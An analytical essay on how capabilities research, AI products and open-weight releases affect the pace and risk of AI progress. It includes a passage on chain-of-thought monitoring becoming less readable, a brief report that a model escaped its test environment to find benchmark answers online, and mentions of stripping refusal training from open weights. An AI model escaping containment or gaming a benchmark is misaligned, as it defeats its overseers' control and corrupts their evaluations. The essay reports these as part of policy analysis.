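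OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, applied reinforcement learning to chains of thought on a much larger scale. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. DeepSeek asked a base model to reason before answering and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the format, without showing it examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's score on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its reasoning grew much longer.

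Without the early finding, this training would have no written reasoning to improve. But a prompt does little to teach a model to check its work or go back after a mistake. Teaching those skills took a strong base model, many problems with checkable answers and a lot of computation. Only a few companies have enough of all three to do this at the frontier.

Figures from Anthropic show how much reasoning training added. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical losses, and the loss of o3, a later reasoning model, is only slightly lower. Yet GPT-4o scores 127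 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, while o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores 137, below both reasoning models, so in this period reasoning training did more for capability than a better base model did.

Written reasoning has also helped safety, because people and other models can read it and catch a system planning something it shouldn't. That benefit may be fading. OpenAI has found that as pretraining improves, its models can do more tasks without writing anything down, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become somewhat less readable. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets the model work outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

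### Whether to look for hidden abilities early

GPT-3 could do arithmetic in steps before anyone knew it could. In his notes, *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak points out that the Google paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and suggests that nobody may be able to reliably evaluate a model's capabilities before its release. The players found the trick much sooner, but still after OpenAI had released the model.

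An undiscovered method of this kind is an overhang, like the chips that accumulate during a pause. Christiano argues for closing overhangs because people who don't know what existing systems can do will underestimate them for longer. Progress then looks slower for a while, and becomes faster and more abrupt when people realise they were wrong. It seems safer to discover that models can reason in steps from one that struggles with multiplication than from one that can already break into computer networks, because safety researchers can then study the ability as it grows.

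The Conjecture researchers answered that there is no clear line between eliminating an overhang and discovering a new capability. Once chain-of-thought prompting was public, labs began training models to reason this way. An ability that is harmless in one model may be harmful in the next, and developers will build it into the next model sooner if they already know about it. Shah replied that Christiano had never denied any of this. Losing time for alignment research is bad and smaller overhangs are good, so the two have to be weighed against each other.

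A commenter in the same thread gave two conditions under which closing an overhang is clearly good: someone would almost certainly close it eventually anyway, and closing it early doesn't affect what happens afterwards. The second condition requires that an impressive demonstration doesn't lead anyone to spend more, that having the ability for longer doesn't give anyone new ideas, and that the overhang isn't the only remaining obstacle to AGI.

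A simple example shows why these conditions matter. Suppose capability rises by one point a year from zero, AI becomes dangerous at ten points, and a hidden method adds two points whenever somebody finds it. AI becomes dangerous in year 8 whether somebody finds the method in year 1 or in year 7. Finding it in year 1 is better, because researchers then have seven years with the method before AI becomes dangerous instead of one, and they avoid a sudden jump from seven points to nine in year 7.

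If nobody would otherwise have found the method before year 10, finding it in year 1 brings the danger forward by two years. If instead the discovery attracts enough money to make all later progress 5% faster, finding it in year 1 brings the danger about three and a half months closer than finding it in year 7 would.

Chain-of-thought prompting was rediscovered repeatedly, which shows that somebody was bound to find it. But it also led to new ideas, including STaR and o1, so an earlier start could have brought those forward too. The commenter advised leaving an overhang alone unless one is confident about both conditions, arguing that the lost time usually does more harm than the surprise. Shah asked for an argument that this is usually so, and nobody in the thread gave a convincing one. The advice is still sensible for anyone planning to publish, since a published method can't be withdrawn.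 A developer that searches its own model for hidden abilities and tells only its safety staff can get much of the benefit with less risk.

### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress means better methods that give the same capability for less computation, or more capability for the same computation. Chain-of-thought reasoning is one example among many. To estimate the overall rate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assume that a model with capability C scores

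σ(α(C − D))

on a test of difficulty D, where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100% and α says how steeply scores on that test rise. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all 1,324 scores, and so compare models that never took the same test.

They then relate capability to F, the number of operations in a model's training run:

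C = k·ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each containing several sizes built to the same recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

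The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on k. The three Llama families separately give factors of five, four and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from one, meaning no progress, to 50. The method also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, an assumption Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test.

Their capability scale also gives a rough estimate of how much recent progress came from better methods. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, and with computation held fixed they would have gained about 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Better methods therefore supplied a little over half of the progress, though the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths. o1 scores 0.51 points higher than GPT-4o, which is nearly a year of progress at the usual rate. Progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024,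 some months before o1 came out, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. The procedure that detected this speedup also reported accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

Kaplan gives methods even more weight, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Several laws use that number as a threshold. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Kaplan also thinks that a developer with no limit on its internal research might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

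Universities still can't afford to train frontier models. A final training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of earlier research, and a model can be cheap to train because its developer spent heavily on finding out how. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning.

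Methods and computation are also harder to separate than the equation suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of engineers who work hard to keep ever faster chips as busy as the old ones were. From outside, the company seems to have bought more computation and made no algorithmic progress, although it needed many inventions to keep the new chips that busy.

### Small experiments and large ones

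Anyone with a few chips can find improvements that show up on small models, but outsiders matter less if improvements show up only on enormous ones. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested how much improvements depend on scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate was that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models, they could account for less than a factor of ten, and published results on other innovations added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation, so small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed.

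However, discovering an improvement that helps mainly at large scale can still take little computation. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips. Chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, needed an enormous model but hardly any computation beyond that.

Muon, a way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, is a more recent example from outside the large labs. Keller Jordan and other programmers developed it in 2024 during an open contest to train a small model as fast as possible. The Chinese company Moonshot then adapted it to train a model on 15.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum post that lists openly published methods, credits Muon alone with roughly doubling efficiency.

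A doubling would be a large effect for a small project. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, it adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 points of capability, which the leading models otherwise gain in two and a half months. If nobody else would have found anything as good, and superintelligence is otherwise five years away, the added risk in the illustrative model used earlier is about 0.11 percentage points, more than Christiano's estimate for all of ChatGPT. But if the leading labs already had something equivalent, the doubling doesn't change their timelines and mainly helps their rivals catch up.

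Outsiders do have chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. However, much of the rest is used to run products. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, while universities still produced the most highly cited research. The shares of computation and models don't show who found the methods used in the models, and citation counts favour those who publish.

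This matters for proposals to slow AI by limiting computation. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition under which work that uses little computation is negligible. A rule based on this definition would have missed the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting but covered the training that turned it into o1. The rule could therefore still delay most of the harm from an idea that took little computation to discover, as long as exploiting the idea takes a lot.

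### When the leading labs keep their discoveries

Google published the transformer in 2017 and chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and anyone could build on them. Companies now guard such findings closely. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

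AI also does a growing share of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development, and proposes tracking how much of a lab's research AI performs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times), and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

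This weakens the general claim, because it makes most outside research less dangerous than it was in 2020. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a published method that doubles efficiency saves the leading labs about five weeks instead of two and a half months, and they are more likely to have it already. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, because the labs reveal little about their methods, so a researcher might spend a year rediscovering something that Anthropic already uses.

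However, a lost month adds more risk as superintelligence gets closer. In the illustrative model, it adds about 0.04 percentage points if the transition is five years away, and about 0.07 if it is one year away. Automated researchers could also test far more published ideas than human staff had time for, so ideas from a neglected paper by a small university group may now be more likely to end up in a frontier model.

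Outside research probably has its largest effect on developers who are behind. Published methods most help those who lack the leaders' private ones, and each gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips they need. The opening post in *backslashN's Shortform* describes a plan for slowing AI that would let researchers publish new methods freely, on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. backslashN worries that if frontier models already need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough too. A university group that makes training cheaper may do little to speed up the most capable system, but considerably more to increase the number of people who can build one nearly as good.

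## Products built on existing models

A company can sell AI without inventing any methods. *AI Capabilities vs. AI Products*, a forum post from March 2023, gives the example of an app that counts calories from photographs of meals, using a model that another company has trained. The founder writes instructions in English and pays the model's developer for each photograph. The post distinguishes capabilities companies, which advance the state of the art, from product companies, which only use it. It raises but doesn't answer the question of whether someone who thinks AI will probably end in disaster can ethically start a product company.

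Two teenagers launched a real app of this kind, the calorie counter Cal AI, in 2024. Founded's *What started as a weekend project in high school* reports that it combined several models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Appetizer Mobile's *myfitnesspal acquires cal ai* (2026), it had seven employees, over 15 million downloads and more than $30 million in annual revenue when its older rival MyFitnessPal bought it. Cal AI adds nothing to what the underlying models can do, so any harm has to come through money, competition or people.

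The distinction is less clear for companies that retrain the models they use. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that fine-tuning and building applications speed up progress less than building larger models, because scale, data and better algorithms will drive the next generation. It last revised that guidance substantially in August 2024, a month before o1 showed how much training can still add once the base model is finished. A company that uses reinforcement learning to improve a coding assistant, unlike one that writes prompts about food, may therefore be doing frontier work.

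### What the fees pay for

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Suppose a calorie app pays Anthropic $1 million a year, which would be a thirtieth of Cal AI's revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate, so the app would supply about 0.0015% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

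If Anthropic's progress rose in proportion to its revenue, five years of these payments would put the company 39 minutes ahead. If money has the diminishing returns that Christiano's guess implies for researchers, the gain would be about 12 minutes. In the illustrative model used earlier, a 12-minute gain adds roughly a one-in-nine-million chance of catastrophe.

That is a tiny probability, but if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is still about 900 lives. The figure depends on the model's made-up inputs, so no founder should base a decision on it. But it shows that a tiny share in causing something very bad isn't necessarily a tiny harm. The same arithmetic applies to benefits, since a very slight improvement in the health of 15 million people also adds up.

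These calculations give the app its average share of everything Anthropic does. Its marginal effect, the difference its leaving would make once everyone had adjusted, is probably smaller. One reason is that part of the fee only pays for the chips that analyse the photographs. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reports that computing and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, although that figure doesn't separate customers' queries from research.

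Anthropic has enough money for its next model but is shorter of chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter mainly because it bought computing on short contracts, which cost much more than its long ones. If an app built on its models leaves, Anthropic can sell the freed capacity to another customer or use it for research, so it loses less than the app's fees.

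Investors could make the effect larger. 吕 reports that some were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which is 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. At that ratio, $1 million of lasting revenue supports $22 million of company value, which Anthropic can raise money against. A single calorie app will almost certainly not change a valuation or a data centre order, but its expected effect is still roughly proportional to its share of revenue. For example, if Anthropic orders another data centre for every extra $1 billion of annual revenue, a customer paying $1 million a year has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an entire extra order.

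It would take 68,000 apps of this size to supply all of Anthropic's revenue. If they all left at once, no other customers could replace them, and Anthropic would have to cut its plans severely. But other customers can replace a single app, so each founder can have a negligible effect even though the industry has a large one.

Some product companies are far bigger than a calorie app. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Some investors guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed it. On the same assumptions as before, a customer that supplied 12% of revenue for five years would put Anthropic about two months ahead, and would be much harder to replace than a calorie app.

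Another reply in the 2023 post to the worry about fees is that many people expected language models to become a commodity, with so many sellers that none would make a profit, and that free models would let some apps avoid paying a developer. These predictions have only partly come true. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still grew by 47%. An app's founder can avoid the fee by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but most of the money still goes to companies that sell access.

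### Rivals and displaced founders

Even an app that pays AI developers nothing might push its rivals to demand stronger models. Since almost anyone can build a calorie counter, competitors may try to win customers by using the most powerful model available, which rewards developers for building better ones. The post replies that a monopolist might invest just as much, citing Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. That comparison is weak because Bell Labs did its own research, while a company with a monopoly on calorie counters would probably rent its model.

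A better reply is that stronger models soon stop making much difference to many products. A photograph of a salad doesn't show how much oil is under the lettuce, and a stronger model can't change that. One of the first improvements Cal AI's users received after the takeover was access to MyFitnessPal's database of 20 million foods.

Nearly every customer of a coding tool benefits from a model that can finish harder programming tasks. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both offer models from several competing developers, so a developer that falls behind can quickly lose business. Models that program better also speed up AI research. Competition among coding tools therefore puts much more pressure on developers to advance the frontier than competition among calorie counters does.

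A more speculative argument is that building a product pushes other people toward frontier work. If one founder builds the calorie counter, whoever would have built it may make a fitness coach instead. The person who would have made the fitness coach moves on to management software, and at the end of the chain somebody takes a senior job at OpenAI. The post replies that news doesn't spread and plans don't change that fast. The displaced founder more likely builds a calorie counter anyway, fails within six months, and returns to ordinary programming or perhaps moves into alignment research. But the post also argues that capabilities work is a more common second choice than alignment, especially while it pays better.

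Nobody has measured such chains, but a rough estimate of their size is possible. One of the experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* put the number of authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, at around 6,000 in 2021. With the same diminishing returns as before, one more researcher among 6,000 would speed up the field by 0.005%, or a little over two hours in five years. If starting the app has a one-in-ten chance of sending somebody into AI research, the expected effect is about 13 minutes, close to the 12 minutes from its fees. A senior scientist at OpenAI would have a larger effect than an average conference author. But starting the app can also slow the frontier slightly, if the founder would otherwise have joined OpenAI.

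### ChatGPT and the demand for AI

A product can also change how much other people are willing to spend. The main evidence is ChatGPT, which added little technically. OpenAI took a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, added example conversations to its usual human-feedback training and put the result on a free web page.

UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and combined its two main AI laboratories in April. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but had kept it for safety research. It began selling access in March 2023, explaining in *Core Views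 on AI Safety* (2023) that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Stanford's 2024 AI Index puts private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Total private investment in AI fell slightly that year, so some of this money was probably diverted from other kinds of AI, but the shift still favoured the large general models that people worry about most.

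Some of this would have happened without ChatGPT. Newspapers had reported on Microsoft's talks with OpenAI in October 2022, and GPT-4 had finished training that August. If GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have set off the same boom, ChatGPT brought it forward by about 15 weeks and can't have shortened timelines by much more than that. Money also takes time to turn into chips and trained models. This makes the top of Habryka's range of eight to 16 weeks look too high, and Christiano's one to four weeks more plausible. However, GPT-3 had been available for two years without causing a comparable boom, so GPT-4 might also have drawn less attention if a free chatbot hadn't come first.

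ChatGPT is good evidence that a product can speed up progress at the frontier when it is the first of its kind and comes from a leading developer. It is much weaker evidence about the thousands of apps that followed. Investors learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted AI, but they learn almost nothing from another calorie-counting app. By autumn 2026 Anthropic alone had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing.

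### Systems built for one job

A company can also train its own system for a single task, and may then pay frontier developers nothing. The benefits are sometimes easy to measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), by Lång and colleagues, reports on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. For the other half, an AI system scored the scans for risk, and only the riskiest got a second reader. Radiologists using the AI system found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. A system trained to find tumours on mammograms can't write software or plan a chain of actions, and it would be little use for building a chatbot.

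AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a harder case because a leading developer, Google DeepMind, built it. But DeepMind trained it on a public archive of protein structures and on comparisons between related proteins, neither of which helps much in training a language model. Its designers used general methods, including the attention mechanism used in transformers, but the builders of general models seem to have learned much less from AlphaFold.

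One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey suggests asking whether work removes a bottleneck to AGI, for example by making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. Better chips, training methods and model designs can all do this. The expert thinks most academic machine learning doesn't, and neither does applying machine learning to a practical problem, where the effect on the problem probably matters more than any effect on timelines. This is a better test than asking who did the work, since the programmers who developed Muon made large models cheaper to train without the backing of a large laboratory.

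Specialised systems can be dangerous without affecting timelines. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a small American company whose model proposed new drug molecules and gave lower scores to those likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers reversed this part of the scoring. In less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, and anyone else would have found them hard to make. Still, a drug-design system can be misused in a way that a tumour detector can't, so specialised systems need to be judged individually.

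### Advice on taking a job

Before GPT-4 came out, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven answered, all anonymously. Because 80,000 Hours chose people for their differing views, the answers show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

Some thought the harm clearly outweighed everything else. One argued that as long as capabilities are ahead of alignment, such work mainly hastens disaster, and that influence over colleagues can't make up for it. Another thought that a few very talented people account for much of the field's progress, so each one who moves to safety both slows capabilities and speeds up alignment. Even some who were open to such jobs warned that people who join a lab to gain skills may come to share their colleagues' optimism without ever hearing a good argument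 for it.

Others thought the harm from one more employee was usually small. The expert who counted 6,000 conference authors argued that people worried about AI would do more good by learning from other fields and influencing the organisations they joined. Another thought the skills junior staff gain probably do more good than their work does harm. A third cared most about trust between the leading labs. This expert would find a capabilities job acceptable if the employee could honestly convince one lab that a rival was about one percentage point less likely to betray it, but thought a tenth of a point might be too little. The expert also advised employees not to tell their employer about any insight that would bring AGI six months closer.

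The points about talent and the 6,000 authors are compatible. If a few people account for much of the progress, most employees contribute less than the average, but exceptional researchers contribute more and can't use the average to excuse their work.

The experts had fewer objections to work that stays behind the frontier. One of the strictest, who thought nobody had a plan to stop AGI from destroying the world, still recommended jobs at companies that don't advance capabilities, don't release their code and don't attract more people into the field. The last condition is difficult for a successful start-up to meet. Young programmers who see headlines such as The Next Web's *MyFitnessPal acquires Cal AI, the viral calorie-tracking app built by teens* learn that they could do the same. By this expert's standard, drawing them into the field may do more harm than the fees the start-up pays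 to use existing models.

Founders sometimes plan to get rich and then pay for safety research. Two objections in the 2023 post are that there may not be time and that power and money change people. But if the founders of an app like Cal AI gave $1 million a year to safety research, they would be giving as much as the app in the earlier example pays Anthropic. The same sum should make more difference in safety research because it is a much smaller field.

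80,000 Hours currently advises against most jobs at frontier companies, including sales, marketing and design, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. It makes exceptions for jobs that directly reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety research and information security. Its suggested alternatives include companies that build AI products without moving the world towards transformative AI, some of them in medicine. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would take the job anyway, because an employer probably chose the applicant expecting better work from them than from the next candidate, and doing harmful work better causes more harm.

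80,000 Hours has ties to the industry it advises on. It discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving that funder, which has since been renamed, to help design Claude's character. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours grew out of, has become too close to AI companies. If these ties bias the advice, they probably bias it towards working at the labs, so the warning against most lab jobs is more credible than the exceptions it makes.

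## Open models that trail the frontier

Cal AI rents models that other companies trained, but Moonshot, the Chinese company that adapted the Muon training method, trains its own and publishes their weights (trained parameters). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and it soon led all open-weight models, although Anthropic already sold a better closed model, one whose weights are kept private. People who claim that advancing AI capabilities makes AI less safe even behind the frontier have to explain how building such a model adds risk when more capable ones already exist.

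*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as having the same base model as its predecessor, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, but with much more reinforcement learning. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's figures for a test of coding agents, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Moonshot sold access to the model for 12 days before publishing the weights on November 4.

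### How far behind it is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score on a common index and the day an open model with that score had its weights published. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By December 3, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level, and no better open model had appeared. Buyers can use the 93-day figure to judge how dated the best open model is. The 64-day figure matters more to anyone preparing defences, because it measures how long the ability was on sale before people could download it.

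The gap has been wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared open and closed models using Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far an open model trails closed ones by finding the closed model that performs most like it and counting the months between their releases. In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 separate hacking tasks and some longer attacks on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model was four months behind on the separate tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long attacks.

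AISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks in December. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the whole attack on one network in three of ten attempts. Claude Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access, did so in two of ten, but these are too few attempts to show that either model is better. Neither model broke into the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had done so. Mythos 5 came out in June, so about five months passed before anyone could download a model as good at these attacks.

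| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at the release of the weights, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | General | 175 days at the release of the weights |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
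| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long attacks on networks | About 5 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may tune their models to tests they can see, so the shorter lags in the table could understate how far open models trail. The comparisons also leave out the leading companies' unreleased models, so the lag behind the real frontier is longer, but outsiders can't use unreleased models to prepare for anything.

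### How a danger spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a model of how abilities spread from the frontier. A developer who spends i dollars on training gets f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price and speed of chips. The methods of the day, f_a, turn those operations into a model with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

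As chips get cheaper and methods improve, the same performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same spending also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Everyone benefits from this, but whoever spends the most still gets the best model, and so tends to reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones.

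A rough formula follows for the delay. If the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with 1/n of the leader's budget reaches that performance after

ln(n) / ln(g) years

With g = 6, roughly the rate at which better methods alone cut costs, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 15 months behind. Someone with $10,000 is about five years behind a leader with $100 million. Open weights remove most of that five-year delay, because the person with $10,000 doesn't have to train a model and only has to wait for a company like Moonshot to catch up. They still have to pay to run the model, but not much. Martin cites AISI's figure of about $42 for each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

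A trailing model can therefore do harm without affecting timelines at all. When a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier, a few companies control it and can monitor customers and ban those who misuse it. Everyone else has until the first comparable open release to prepare. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining weak points every six months. After seven months 45% are left, after five months 56%, and after 64 days 78%. An open release after five months instead of seven would give attackers 26% more targets on the day it appears.

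If a rival would have released an equally capable open model a month later anyway, defenders lost only one month of preparation because of Moonshot's release. Most of the added risk comes from publishing the weights. If Moonshot had trained the same model but kept it on its own servers, defenders would have lost much less, since the company could still monitor users and withdraw access.

A lead of a few months helps defenders more in some fields than in others. Software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour the attacker, because even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. New drugs also take much longer to develop than software patches, so a five-month lead is less useful there.

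Even in software, defenders can be too slow. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start on finding flaws gives defenders little protection against this, and the remedy is to ship updates sooner.

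There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's cyber risks started to materialise in October, when a burst of critical software flaws came to light. But people who disclose flaws are usually trying to get them fixed, and Lambert thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working". Earlier that month, Stewart (2026) had linked in *The Epoch Brief* to Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. Both pieces came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so they provide little evidence about its effects.

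### Taking out the hacking material

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. It then ran its own test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws. According to Constantin, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

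The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The rest probably came with the model's general improvement at programming, since anyone who can understand a large program and test changes to it has most of the skills needed to attack it. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests, which were run after the cuts.

In the example where defenders fix half of the weak points every six months, cutting the success rate from 90.5% to 81% does about as much good as holding the weights back for one more month. Unlike filtering, delay helps against every danger at once, including those that nobody at Moonshot thought to test for. A trailing developer could both filter and delay to make its release safer. Moonshot sold access for 12 days before publishing the weights, which was a very short delay.

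Filtering training data makes more sense for an open model than teaching it to refuse. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and many open models barely refuse anyway. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI got no refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro either. Adding knowledge that a model never had is harder than reversing refusal training, though someone with suitable data and enough chips could try. Filtering may work better for dangers that depend on specialised facts, as some in biology do, than for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

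Moonshot's effort also has to be judged against other open models. By its own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was no better at exploiting single flaws than the best open model already available. It was better at carrying out a whole attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. A developer that tests only single skills can miss what its model does when it combines them.

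Nobody can recall published weights after such a mistake is discovered. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. If Anthropic discovered something similar in one of its models, it could withdraw that model from all its customers. Moonshot can publish a better-behaved successor to Kimi K3, but people who already have the weights can keep using them.

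### Whether trailing developers hurry the leaders

A company that is six months ahead can spend four months testing a new model and still be the first to sell one that good, but a company that is only three months ahead can't. A trailing developer that narrows the gap can therefore make it harder for the leaders to be cautious, even if it never overtakes them. Leading companies have an interest in blaming competitors for their own speed, so their behavior when competition eases is more useful evidence than their explanations.

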